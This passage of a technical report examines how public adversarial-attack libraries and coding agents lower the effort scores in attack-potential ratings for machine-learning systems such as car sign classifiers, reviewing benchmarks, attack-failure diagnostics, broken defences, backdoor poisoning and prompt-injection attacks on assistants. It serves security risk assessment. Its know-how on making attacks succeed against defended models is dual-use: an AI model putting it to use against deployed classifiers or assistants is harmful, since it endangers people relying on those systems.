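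The speed of repeating an attack can matter as much as its maturity. Exploitation scores 3 points if it takes more than an hour but less than a day, and 0 if it takes less than an hour. If the follower could finish within an hour, the mature attack would score 6 for time and expertise instead of 9. The scale is also steeper for exploitation time than for identification time, since more than a month scores 8 points for exploitation and 5 for identification. A tool that makes a slow attack quick to repeat can therefore remove more points than one that makes it quick to develop.

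The February 2025 EU edition has the same values for time and expertise, so the totals of 15 and 9 still hold. The European group of certification authorities endorsed the edition in March 2025, but its legal status was unsettled when ENISA published it because the European Commission had not yet adopted it. The Commission had adopted the previous version in January 2024.

The size of the reduction depends on the rating table as well as on the tool, and other products have different tables. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers larger devices with protective enclosures, such as tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours at the wheel. It has the same two phases, a similar maturity rule and the same passage about freely distributed tools, but it gives fewer points for expertise and slightly fewer for a quick exploitation. The same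 example would score 10 points for the new attack and 6 for the mature one, a fall of 4 points instead of 6.

For automated attacks, the same document counts a working day as 8 hours and divides unattended machine time by three. An attack program that runs by itself for 24 hours therefore counts as one day of elapsed time.

### Surrogates in the smartcard rules

The EU smartcard edition also covers a situation much like using a surrogate model. Some attacks on smartcards use machine learning to recover a secret key from a chip's power consumption. The attacker first has to train a model on a chip whose key is known. If the product doesn't allow this, the attacker may be able to train on a "sibling product", a similar device that is already on the market and has fewer protections.

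Evaluators score how hard it is to get the special sample they used for training, from 0 points if it is public to 9 if the manufacturer keeps it under the tightest control. If a sibling product would serve the same purpose, they have to adjust the score for its availability. A sibling that anyone can buy may still score 2 points if it isn't public knowledge that it can replace the special sample. Those points cover the effort of discovering this and putting the sibling to use.

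A similar rule would suit a case where an attacker suspects that a car's sign classifier was adapted from a well-known public model. Downloading the public model takes too little effort to score, but working out that it resembles the car's classifier might take enough. None of the car standard's five factors covers that discovery separately, so an analyst would have to include it under elapsed time or expertise.

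### Software and cars

Some people who use the smartcard method also criticize it. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists problems with applying it to software. O'Donoghue chairs the group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices. He argues that the method concentrates on physical attacks because smartcard software is simple, and that people use it where it was never meant to apply because there are few established alternatives. For connected devices, remote attacks usually matter more, and the greatest danger is an attack that scales to many devices.

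His slides outline three levels of software attack. Low-level attacks require little expertise on the target, limited time, and publicly accessible tools and scripts. Medium-level attacks use homemade or adapted tools, and advanced attacks allow significant time and expertise for developing tools. Running an attack from a library unchanged would be low-level, while modifying the library for a particular target would be at least medium. The levels are still a proposal, and the slides don't assign points to them.

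The risk rating method for web applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives a weakness the highest score for ease of exploit, 9 out of 9, if there are "automated tools available".

The example table in ISO/SAE 21434 gives each factor one score, with no split between identification and exploitation, so the analyst has to decide whose effort to count. Suppose an attack needs only public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. An expert who takes six weeks to develop it scores 23 points (low feasibility), while a proficient follower who takes a week to reproduce it scores 4 (high feasibility).

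## How much skill does a library attack still need?

The proficient follower in the last example can finish in a week only if they get public code to work about as well as its developer did. Researchers have tested the code in detail but know much less about the people who might use it.

### One attack, several implementations

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 published attacks. The code came from six public libraries (ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and, where available, from the inventors of each attack. The targets were nine image classifiers. Five classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and four classified photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. One model in each group had no defence.

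The researchers left nearly every setting at its default, as a user who didn't understand the settings would. They also limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image. An attack like PGD needs a forward pass to get a prediction and a backward pass to get a gradient at each step, so it could take 1,000 steps.

Almost any attack can fool a classifier if it is allowed to change the image beyond recognition, so Cinà and colleagues measured how small a change each attack needed. For each model, they plotted the share of images it still classified correctly against the size of change allowed. The curve starts at the model's normal accuracy and falls as the allowed change grows. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area under it.

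They then drew the curve of an imaginary best attack. For every image, this attack uses the smallest successful change that any of the implementations found. The *optimality score* compares the two curves:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

- ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack.
- ε₀ is the size of change at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image.
- A is the area under the tested attack's curve, up to ε₀.
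- A* is the area under the best attack's curve.

The product ρ · ε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack never worked. For a model with an accuracy of 0.9 and an ε₀ of 2, this area is 1.8. If the best attack reduces it to 0.8 and the tested attack reduces it to 1.3, they remove 1.0 and 0.5 respectively, so the tested attack scores 0.5 divided by 1.0, or 50%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%. The published scores are averages over several models.

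Some implementations of the same attack scored very differently. The examples below include APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and EAD, another gradient-based attack.

| Attack | Images | How the change is measured | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | CIFAR-10 | sum of all changes | 90.9% (inventors' code) | 26% (ART) |
| APGD | CIFAR-10 | largest single change | 97.5% (inventors' code, AdvLib) | 77.5% (ART) |
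| APGD | ImageNet | largest single change | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (inventors' code) |
| EAD | CIFAR-10 | sum of all changes | 70% (Foolbox) | 53.3% (ART) |

Cinà and colleagues trace the gap in the first row to one default setting: ART starts APGD from five random points, while the other two versions start from one. The extra starting points, which normally help, used up the budget before the attack could try smaller changes. An attacker who can leave a computer running overnight doesn't face that limit. The algorithms may also differ, because the detailed results list the 90.9% under a variant of APGD designed for this way of measuring change.

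An attack can also score low and still succeed. With no limit on the size of the change, ART's APGD fooled the CIFAR-10 models on 98.8% of images, but it made larger changes than necessary. That matters to someone who has to keep an altered image from looking suspicious, and much less to someone putting a visible sticker on a stop sign. A few implementations did much worse. One Foolbox attack, listed as BB, succeeded on only about 43% of images even with no limit, which suggests a problem with the attack or its settings.

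The best implementations came mostly from AdvLib, Foolbox and the inventors' own code, and seldom from ART, CleverHans or DeepRobust. But even the better sources can supply a weak implementation. On ImageNet, the inventors' APGD scored far below AdvLib's version, and the two had different default loss functions. A user would have to know what a loss function does to suspect that this difference was the cause.

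The researchers announce five programming errors, but their results section describes only three crashes and a missing feature:

- The inventors' code for BB crashes if its starting images don't all fool the model.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on certain labels.
- One version of the FMN attack in Foolbox crashes while limiting the size of the change.
- Only AdvLib lets the user set a different limit for each image.

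AttackBench's scores are a best case for the user. The benchmark tested the attack code without testing whether a person could install a library on an unfamiliar machine, choose an attack and decide whether to believe the result. It also saved the best altered image that each attack produced along the way, even if the library would have returned a worse one.

On the other hand, the researchers publish their ranking online, so a follower who doesn't know that two implementations of APGD differ can look up the better one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on off-the-shelf attack code without validating it. The warning is meant for safety testers, who could approve a weak model because they attacked it with weak code, whereas an attacker with weak code loses only the time spent on the attempt.

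### Failure without an error message

A gradient attack can fail without crashing, so the user may not know that anything is wrong. It can run to the end and leave nearly every image correctly labelled, even though a working attack would have fooled the model easily. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways this happens.

| What goes wrong | What the user has to notice | General remedy |
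|---|---|---|
| Part of the model gives no usable gradient | the gradient is zero or undefined | substitute a gradient for that part |
| The model behaves randomly or erratically | tiny changes to the image make the loss jump | average over many variations |
| The code returns the last image it tried | an earlier image had already fooled the model | keep the best image |
| The attack stops too early | the loss is still improving at the end | take more steps or change their size |
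| The attack ignores the defence | images fool the undefended copy but not the real model | include the defence in the calculation |
| The search gets stuck | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | choose a different loss function |

The third failure is a fault that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks, which they call the four most-used Python libraries for making adversarial examples. PGD can alter an image until it fools the model, then take another step and end on an image that the model classifies correctly. The code returns that last image and reports that the attack failed. In the original test of one defence, this happened with 23% of the images.

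An attack's success flag shows "failed" whether the model is robust or the attack is faulty. A simple way to check for a faulty attack, which needs no mathematics, is to run it with no limit on how much it can change the image. It can then turn a photograph of a stop sign into a photograph of anything else, so it should always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is at fault. A beginner could run this check in a few minutes, but only if they knew about it.

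Even specialists had missed this kind of attack failure. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD against six defences recently published at leading conferences. With the limit on perturbation size removed, every defence still resisted on at least two of the ten images in the check. The researchers conclude that the robustness figures for all six were unreliable, but they didn't show how far a better attack would lower them.

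Pintor and colleagues' code for detecting the six failures is public. A program can also apply some of the remedies, such as keeping the best image or adding more steps. They say that including a defence in the attack, or finding a loss function that gets the search moving again, is much harder to automate. Their tool therefore lowers the skill needed to notice a failure more than the skill needed to fix it.

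### Models with and without a defence

Most of these problems hardly arise with an undefended model. When Pintor and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps against an ordinary network, the network misclassified all 100 test images, and none of their checks found a fault in the attack. Someone following a library's manual could have achieved the same result.

They also attacked a model whose developers had included adversarial examples in its training. The model still classified 48 of the 100 images correctly because it was harder to fool. The checks again found no mistake in the attack for a more skilled attacker to correct, though such an attacker might have gained a little.

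Seven other defences looked strong only because the attacks on them had failed. The researchers chose most of them because earlier work had already shown their evaluations to be wrong. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly. "Original test" is a rerun of the defence developers' own evaluation, and the last column gives the result after Pintor and colleagues corrected the attack by hand.

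| Defence | Original test | Two versions of APGD | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes gradients vanish (defensive distillation) | 95 | 99 and 0 | 1 |
| Passing on only the strongest signals in each layer | 67 | 35 and 28 | 9 |
| Random changes to the input image | 32 | 12 and 12 | 0 |
| Several deliberately different models | 48 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| A detector for altered images | 77 | 3 and 68 | 1 |
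| JPEG compression of the input | 74 | 51 and 70 | 1 |
| An extra class for rejected images | 75 | 2 and 20 | 3 |

The machine-learning researchers who ran the original tests had published work on adversarial examples, so the rating standards would count them as experts. They still mistook a faulty attack for a strong defence. Their incentives may explain part of this, since a weak attack makes the researcher's own defence look good. An attacker wants the attack to succeed and is more likely to keep trying.

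Many published defences have failed under later testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen, all published after other researchers had issued guidelines for testing defences properly. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They add that specialists no longer regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, which suggests that it has become fairly routine for a small group of people.

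Each defence needs its own analysis because each one stops the attack for a different reason. The JPEG defence gives no useful gradient, so its developers had attacked the model without the compression and hoped that the resulting images would also fool the model with it. This mostly failed, and the corrected attack approximated the missing gradient instead. That change would not have helped against the group of different models, where the developers had stopped PGD after only ten steps. With the rejection class, the attack kept producing images that the model rejected, so Pintor and colleagues changed the attack's objective.

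An attacker may run into the same obstacles in a system that nobody meant to defend. For example, a camera system might compress or resize an image before the classifier receives it, and either step could interfere with the gradient. Attacking a sign classifier with no security features may therefore still require some of this analysis.

### Attacks with no settings to choose

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove the hand-tuning. It runs a fixed combination of attacks and has no settings for the user to adjust. The combination includes the two versions of APGD in the table, a third gradient attack, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, automatically runs AutoAttack on submitted models.

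The APGD column shows roughly how much expertise the automation replaces. A user who runs both versions and takes the better result comes within three percentage points of the hand-corrected attack on four of the seven defences. One of the four is the group of different models, where the original test had taken too few steps. The automated attack does worse against the two defences with random or erratic behaviour and much worse against JPEG compression, where 51% of the images keep their correct labels, compared with 1% under the hand-corrected attack.

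These runs covered only part of AutoAttack. Its black-box component might have done better against the JPEG defence, because it doesn't depend on the missing gradient. AutoAttack's developers have added warnings for some of the problems in the earlier table, such as random behavior and zero gradients. A user who sees a warning learns that the result is doubtful but still has to know what to do about it.

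Adaptive AutoAttack goes further by automatically trying different settings and loss functions, so the user needs less skill. Pintor and colleagues report that it beats AutoAttack by some margin but takes much more computing.

The remaining gap won't matter to many attackers, because they may need only one success, whereas a researcher has to find out how a defence performs on every image. Even the uncorrected JPEG attack left about a quarter of the images with wrong labels (including any the model would have got wrong anyway). That could be enough for someone trying to get any one of many possible pictures past a content filter. An attacker who needs a model to misread a particular stop sign at a particular junction can't choose among a hundred images, and is more likely to need the corrected attack.

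### Can coding agents supply the skill?

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs, reads the results and decides what to try next. If an agent could diagnose a failed attack, its user wouldn't need to.

Carlini and colleagues tested agents on almost exactly this task. Their benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Twenty-four are real defences rewritten for a self-study course to be short and easy to analyse, and the other 51 are the code behind 46 research papers. For each defence, the agent could receive the paper, the code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images to alter and a limit on how much it could change each one. An attack counted as successful if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its original value.

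| Agent's language model | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (about 12%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (about 22%) |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 9 of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the research code, where the main text gives 6.)

The exercises and the research code contain the same kind of defence, so most of the gap probably comes from the state of the code. Research code is often badly documented, and the relevant part can be hard to find among a thousand irrelevant lines. Some of it is also outdated. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

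The researchers also had trouble with old code. They started with 211 suitable papers and couldn't run most of the code, even after a few hours of effort on each. An attacker who has obtained a supplier's classifier has one advantage, because the supplier must have a working version.

The agent had to work in four stages, which Carlini and colleagues modelled on how a person would proceed. The numbers below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 research implementations.

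| Stage | Defences that passed |
|---|---|
| Put the model into a standard form that takes images and returns probabilities | 31 |
| Make it produce gradients | 22 |
| Run a simple one-step attack that works | 13 |
| Extend this to a full attack such as PGD | 11 |

The agent failed on 40 defences. On 29 of those, it never reached an attack because it got stuck preparing the model, a step that an attack toolkit also leaves to its user. Only two failures came at the last stage, where a toolkit helps most. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never correctly identified a fix, and this is where a specialist in adaptive attacks is most useful.

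The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model, so an attacker can afford many failures. The agent took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card, apparently for the whole set of 75 defences, which would be about 20 to 45 minutes each.

However, some of the expertise was in the instructions Carlini and colleagues gave the agent. They first tried existing general-purpose coding agents, which broke none of the defences. The results in the tables come from an agent they built for this task, with the four stages laid out in advance. The benchmark is public, so other people can reuse that work as they would an attack library.

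*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a wider range of attacks, using 70 challenges from Crucible, an online platform where people practise attacking AI systems. Each challenge hides a short code, and finding it proves that the attack worked. Each model had to attack the target by writing Python, without being able to look inside it. The model received the same description and starter code as a human participant, could take up to 100 steps, and normally had ten attempts at each challenge.

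Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once, and 46.9% of its attempts succeeded. Difficulty made a large difference:

| Difficulty | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average of all 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.1% | 31.7% |
| Medium | 31.7% | 10.7% |
| Hard | 14.0% | 1.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 47.5% of its attempts at challenges that involved fooling an image classifier. None of the six best models succeeded at any of the equivalent audio challenges. Dawson and colleagues report effort in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. A successful attempt used about 8,600 tokens on average, and a failed one used about 49,000.

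Dawson and colleagues also say that the agents were thousands of times faster than people on hard challenges. On one easier challenge, 82% of the 180 people who tried it succeeded, in an average of 41.6 hours, while most of the models needed less than two minutes. But the human times can't all be hours of work, since the average for another challenge is 2,440 hours, more than a year of full-time employment. They presumably include time people spent sleeping or doing something else. The agents' times cover only successful attempts. All four researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the platform and so has an interest in the benchmark's reputation.

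Both benchmarks tested models from early 2025 or before. They show what an attacker could do then, but the models' failures are poor evidence of what agents can't do in late 2026. Newer results come from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents started from a library of existing attacks and, without further human help, devised new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides a ready-made adaptive attack that hides instructions in material an AI assistant reads. Five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed attack on one assistant, but the adaptive attack got past four of them.

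Both results concern inventing an attack and adapting it to a defence, the skills that a library seemed to leave to the expert. Neither shows that an agent can fool a car's sign classifier. The *Claudini* agents also had a collection of attack code to build on, so public toolkits can make agents, as well as people, more capable.

### Layman, proficient or expert?

None of these studies gave a toolkit to people without machine-learning training and recorded how far they got. The AIRTBench results come closest, because they list how many people tried and solved each challenge, but they don't include the participants' backgrounds. The choice between the layman and proficient ratings therefore depends on indirect evidence.

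The proficient level fits well when the model is undefended and the attacker already has its files. PGD works with ordinary settings, and a poor implementation mostly makes the change to the input more visible. A layman with a coding agent might also succeed, since agents often solved textbook-style tasks in tests. But those agents had starter code or a working model, and a layman would first have to obtain the equivalent for the real target. An analyst who chooses layman should record the assumption that the attacker can do so.

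The expertise needed to attack a defended model depends on what is stopping the attack. If the attack only needs more steps or a better step size, a proficient person with AutoAttack can probably succeed. If the model has a random component or a step with no gradient, the first attacker is still likely to need expert skill. Even here, an expert rating is harder to justify than it was before the 2025 agents, which broke about one in five defences in research code at a few dollars each. Where adversarial training has made the model harder to fool, a higher expertise score would be misleading, because the obstacle is the model's robustness rather than a lack of skill.

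A security team's failure to carry out an attack does not show that only an expert could succeed. If ART's default attack fails against the team's sign classifier, an outsider using Foolbox, AdvLib or AutoAttack may still succeed at the first attempt. Before raising the required skill level to expert, the team should check that the attack works when there is no limit on how much it can change the input, and try the best public implementation it can find.

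## How have published risk methods rated attacks run from a library?

Five methods for rating attacks on machine-learning models were published between 2021 and 2025. Only one gives an attack a higher score because a library includes it, although two were developed by researchers who ran attacks from ART.

### Measuring an attack while it runs

*RMF* (2024) describes the Risk Measurement Framework, a program built on ART that records what an attack requires and how much damage it does. The framework follows ISO/IEC 27004, a standard for measuring how well an organisation's information security works.

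The researchers tested it with a backdoor attack on a road-sign classifier. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some of the training images so that the trained model gives a wrong label whenever a certain pattern appears. The researchers trained a small network on German road signs, using images only 30 pixels wide, and altered half of the training images so that the model would answer with label 10. They gave the network no defences because they wanted to find the greatest possible damage and the least possible effort.

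Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06. Three related measures (precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines them) fell from at least 0.94 to 0.02 or less. The framework recorded the effort in three separate ways:

- The attack took 21 steps. Ten concerned what the attacker has to know about the model, six concerned reaching the goal, and five concerned producing a chosen or random wrong label.
- Training and attack together took 1,037 seconds, about 17 minutes, on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3060 Ti.
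- The computer used 9% of its processor capacity and about 8.1 GB of graphics memory.

The researchers conclude that they can't combine these into a single value for effort, because seconds, megabytes and steps have no common scale. A user of the framework has to interpret them separately, alongside a fourth value for the damage. (The published damage value is 4.62. The stated method subtracts each of the four accuracy measures from 1 and adds the results, which gives 3.89.)

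The Common Criteria method can combine unlike quantities, such as a month of work and an expert's skill, only because its drafters decided how many points each is worth. *RMF* suggests that someone has to choose these values because measurements alone can't determine them.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much ART helps an attacker, because it reflects how complicated the attack is rather than how much work is left to do. The researchers derived the steps from the attacks in the library, and each step is a sub-goal the attacker has to reach. Choosing a backdoor is one step, and implementing an optimisation function is another, even though an ART user doesn't have to write that function. Someone who wrote the whole attack from a research paper would get the same total of 21.

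### Why 17 minutes is not the elapsed time

The 1,037 seconds are the computing time for training the classifier and carrying out the attack. Elapsed time in the rating standards also includes preparation. The attacker would have to find out how the supplier collects its training images, learn to use the library, test some altered images and get them into the supplier's data. The elapsed-time score on the car standard's scale would be 4 if that took three weeks and 17 if it took two months, and the computing time would not change either score.

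Some of the 17 minutes may not be the attacker's time. In a real backdoor attack, the supplier trains the model and unknowingly builds in the backdoor. The attacker needs to train a model only to rehearse the attack or, in some versions, to compute the altered images.

A more precise measurement of running time wouldn't help much either. Anything up to a day scores 0, so a computer 80 times slower would get the same score. The measurement is more useful for the equipment factor, because it shows that an ordinary gaming computer is enough for this attack, at least against a network this small.

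The effort figures omit the attack's largest requirement, which is access to the training data. The researchers could alter half of the training images because the images were on their own computer. In the 133,000-image dataset they describe, that could mean tens of thousands of altered images. An outsider would have to get that many into a supplier's collection unnoticed, and ART doesn't provide that access.

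### Leaving out elapsed time

Kühr and colleagues used the attack-potential method from ISO/SAE 21434 to rate published attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles. Their results table lists 38 attacks, although the text mentions 35. They scored four of the five factors and left out elapsed time because, they say, most of the attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware, which distorts the factor's meaning. They don't explain this further. A rater working from research papers would also have trouble finding out how many weeks each attack took to develop.

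Without elapsed time, the highest possible total falls from 57 points to 38, but Kühr and colleagues kept the standard's rating bands. Leaving out elapsed time has the same effect as assuming that every attack takes no more than a day. Because elapsed time can only add points, omitting it can only make an attack look more feasible.

Suppose a sticker attack requires white-box knowledge (11 points in their version), works from up to 10 metres away (1), and needs a proficient person (3) with standard equipment (0). These four factors total 15 points. The table shows how the rating changes if the analyst also counts elapsed time.

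| Time needed | Total with elapsed time | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 16, medium | 15, medium |
| One month | 19, medium | 15, medium |
| Two months | 32, very low | 15, medium |

In their risk matrix, a severe impact has a risk value of 4 at medium feasibility and 1 at very low. If a toolkit cut the time needed for this attack from two months to a week, the full method would raise the risk from 1 to 4. The shortened method would give 4 in both cases.

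The shortened method comes close to rating an attack as if the attacker were repeating someone else's work and already had a finished script. That may be reasonable for an attack in Foolbox, but the method makes the same assumption about an attack whose inventors never released their code.

Two of their other choices make attacks look harder. White-box knowledge always scores 11 points, the standard's score for strictly confidential information, even if the supplier adapted a model that anyone can download. Remote access scores 10, the highest value for the window of opportunity. That makes sense for changes to the digital image, which usually require a break-in.

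A white-box attack on the digital image, such as PGD, therefore has 21 points before the analyst considers skill or equipment. With standard equipment, the total is 27 points (very low feasibility) if the attack takes an expert and 24 (low feasibility) if it takes a proficient person. A toolkit could still change the rating through the expertise score, and could also affect the equipment score. Kühr and colleagues don't mention public code when describing either factor.

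Their results for physical attacks partly reflect these choices. The six lowest-risk attacks all required white-box knowledge, though most could have a major or severe impact. Two of the five high-risk attacks, blinding the camera with light and shining a laser at objects in view, needed only standard equipment and minimal expertise. Neither requires knowledge of the model, so a library that computes gradients would add little.

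### Scoring access instead of effort

Two methods from Ben-Gurion University in Israel concentrate on what the attacker can reach and what they know about the target.

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, asked eight experts in security and attacks on machine learning to compare attributes of attacks in pairs. One question was whether it is harder for an attacker to get data similar to the model's training data or to manipulate what a sensor records. The researchers converted the answers into weights and used them to calculate a severity score for each type of attack. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers regard anything above 0.6 as strong.

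The experts considered access to the deployed model's file the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain. They also thought it was hard to get access to the training data, but easy to get similar data or to manipulate what a sensor records. The attacks with the highest severity scores therefore needed little access:

- Some evasion attacks need only the model's final decision on each input.
- Others use a surrogate model trained on similar data.
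- Extraction attacks need little more than the ability to query the model.

The experts scored poisoning attacks, which include backdoors, fairly low despite the harm they can do, because the attacker has to be able to change the training data. *RMF*, however, describes its own poisoning attack as a critical risk. The two results are compatible because *RMF* measured what happened after half of the images had been altered, while the experts also judged how hard it would be to alter them. A feasibility rating has to include that difficulty.

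Bitton and colleagues name CleverHans, ART and Foolbox as tools for measuring a model's robustness, but they don't say that an attack becomes more severe if one of these libraries contains it. Such a factor would fit naturally under attack complexity, one of their four main categories. The difficulties they discuss come from the target instead. For example, a company may try out each new model on a small share of its users before adopting it.

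They also calculate the risk of a whole attack path by multiplying its impact by the likelihood of each exploit along it. For the machine-learning step, the likelihood depends on how well the attack performs, in three levels. Their example compares two ways to make a model give a wrong output:

| Attack path | Likelihood of each exploit | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model and craft an altered input | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
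| Break into a web server, then a database, then poison the training data | 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

They conclude that the company should deal with the query attack first. However, the example gives the poisoning attack a likelihood of 0.35 because its performance is low, while the paper's general formula gives 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low. Under the printed formula, the second path would also have a risk of about 0.2, and neither would take priority. They probably intended the example's version, since an attack that performs well should be more likely to succeed. In both versions, the likelihood of the machine-learning step doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

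Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present a more automated method for people who know their own system but have no expertise in attacking models. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire with a particular attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. The method then rates a long list of attacks with two main calculations:

feasibility = score(f₁) × score(f₂) × … × score(fₙ)

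likelihood = scaled feasibility × published success rate

Each f is a factor that matters for the attack, with a score from 0 to 1 taken from the questionnaire. Higher scores favour the attacker. The method multiplies the scores, so a single 0 rules the attack out. For example, three factors with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 give a feasibility of 0.2 before scaling. The method calculates separate likelihoods for digital and physical versions of an attack, combines them, and multiplies the result by a score for impact.

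The method has 18 factors, listed in an appendix. They include how easily the attacker can change the training data, what feedback the model gives, how easily the attacker can alter its inputs, and how much the attacker knows about the model. None of them is expertise, time, equipment or the availability of code, although Shapira and colleagues say that their method evaluates the attacker's skills and resources. An owner might think of a public toolkit when asked how easy something is for an employee, but none of the questions is about toolkits.

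Shapira and colleagues used a language model to collect FRAME's published success rates from research papers. They checked 50 of the records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. The rates reflect the attacker's skill indirectly, because the researchers who achieved them had working code and usually knew how to adjust it. FRAME applies the rates to any attacker, so it effectively assumes that a customer or an employee could do as well. That is often realistic for an undefended model, but library implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in quality.

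Adding a nineteenth factor for public code might have less effect than expected, because of how the method scales feasibility. It takes the logarithm of each attack's feasibility and places the result on a scale from 0, for the least feasible attack on that system, to 1, for the most feasible:

scaled feasibility = (log F − min) / (max − min)

F is the attack's feasibility before scaling, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of log F among all attacks of that type, digital or physical. (The method also adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) Suppose a new toolkit doubled F for every attack. Every logarithm, including min and max, would rise by log 2, so the increases would cancel out and the scaled scores would stay the same, as long as no attack had a feasibility of exactly zero. A factor for code could therefore show that one attack had become easier than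 another, but not that attacks in general had become easier. That suits a method for deciding which threat to deal with first, but it would be a serious weakness in a rating with fixed bands.

### Giving library attacks a higher score

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) assigns an explicit value to public code. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to achieve it below. The analyst assigns a probability to each of the lowest steps, then combines these probabilities to get the probability of the goal.

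Their formula for the step that crafts the adversarial example is:

probability = error rate × frequency

The error rate is the share of test images on which the attack fools the model. The frequency is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how easy the attack is to use. For example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the gradient, is available in ART and other libraries. Robust physical perturbations (RP2), a method for making stickers that fool a classifier, was available only as experimental code on GitHub. Yamaguchi and Aoki argue that FGSM should have a higher frequency than RP2 because an attacker would have to build a program from the RP2 code. In their experiments, they used a frequency of 0.9 for attacks packaged in ART and 0.7 for all others.

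Suppose an attack fools a model on 80% of test images. Its probability is 0.72 if ART includes it and 0.56 if not. A sticker attack also needs two ordinary steps, getting information about the model and putting the stickers on the sign. If each of these has a probability of 0.1, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.0072 with a library attack and 0.0056 with other code.

The library affects the result much less than the ordinary steps can. Replacing 0.7 with 0.9 raises a scenario's probability by 29%, and moving every attack in the tree into ART couldn't raise the total by more than that. In the experiments, the ordinary steps had probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1, so the analyst's judgement of a single step could change a scenario's result tenfold.

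Yamaguchi and Aoki's test on a classifier of clothing images shows how much more access matters. They calculated the probability of a successful attack with different protections:

| Protection | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 |
| Training the model on adversarial examples | 0.00158 |
| Making query access half as likely | 0.000538 |
| Blocking accounts that send too many queries | 0.0000279 |

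Blocking accounts reduced the probability to less than 3% of its original value, because attacks that queried the model had been the easiest. Training on adversarial examples stopped most of the attacks that used a surrogate, but it raised the overall result by about 50% because one query attack worked better against the new model. That increase is larger than any that ART could cause.

Yamaguchi and Aoki don't show how they arrived at 0.9 and 0.7. The trouble Carlini and colleagues had running research code suggests that a maintained library saves effort, which gives some support to the direction of the difference. But the attack-tree experiments don't show whether the difference should be about 29%. Yamaguchi and Aoki also took 11 of their 13 attack programs from ART and wrote the other two themselves, so the value of 0.7 covers both code that anyone can download from GitHub and attacks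 that someone still has to program.

Yamaguchi and Aoki define "frequency" as how often attackers use a method, but also say it represents the method's difficulty. A feasibility rating in the car standard covers only the difficulty. An analyst could still borrow the distinction between library and research code, but would have to express it as a difference in time, expertise or equipment.

### The five methods compared

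| Method | How it scores effort | How it treats public tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues | expert weights for the attacker's access and knowledge and for the attack's complexity | mentions libraries only as tests of robustness |
| Yamaguchi and Aoki | error rate times frequency, then the probabilities of the other steps | frequency of 0.9 for attacks in ART, 0.7 for others |
| *RMF* | separate figures for steps, running time and computer use | runs the attack from ART, but counts steps that ART performs |
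| Kühr and colleagues | points for expertise, knowledge, distance and equipment, without elapsed time | doesn't mention them; they would fit under equipment |
| Shapira and colleagues | product of the relevant factors out of 18, then a published success rate | has no factor for available code |

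## How far should the expertise, time and equipment scores fall?

None of the five methods converts a public library into points on the car standard's scale. The points measure the effort of a whole attack path, and a library removes only some of its steps, so to assign them an analyst has to work out which steps remain.

### Rating what is left

The analyst can proceed like this:

1. Write out the whole path, from obtaining a model to seeing the car misread the sign.
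2. Mark the steps that public code covers, preferably after running the code.
3. Estimate what a follower would still have to do at each step.
4. Combine the estimates into one score per factor. Add up the times, and take the highest level for expertise and for equipment.

The table applies this to a printed patch. The target is a sign classifier that anyone can download, and the attack is in a library. All the entries are illustrative assumptions.

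| Step | What the follower still has to do | Time | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
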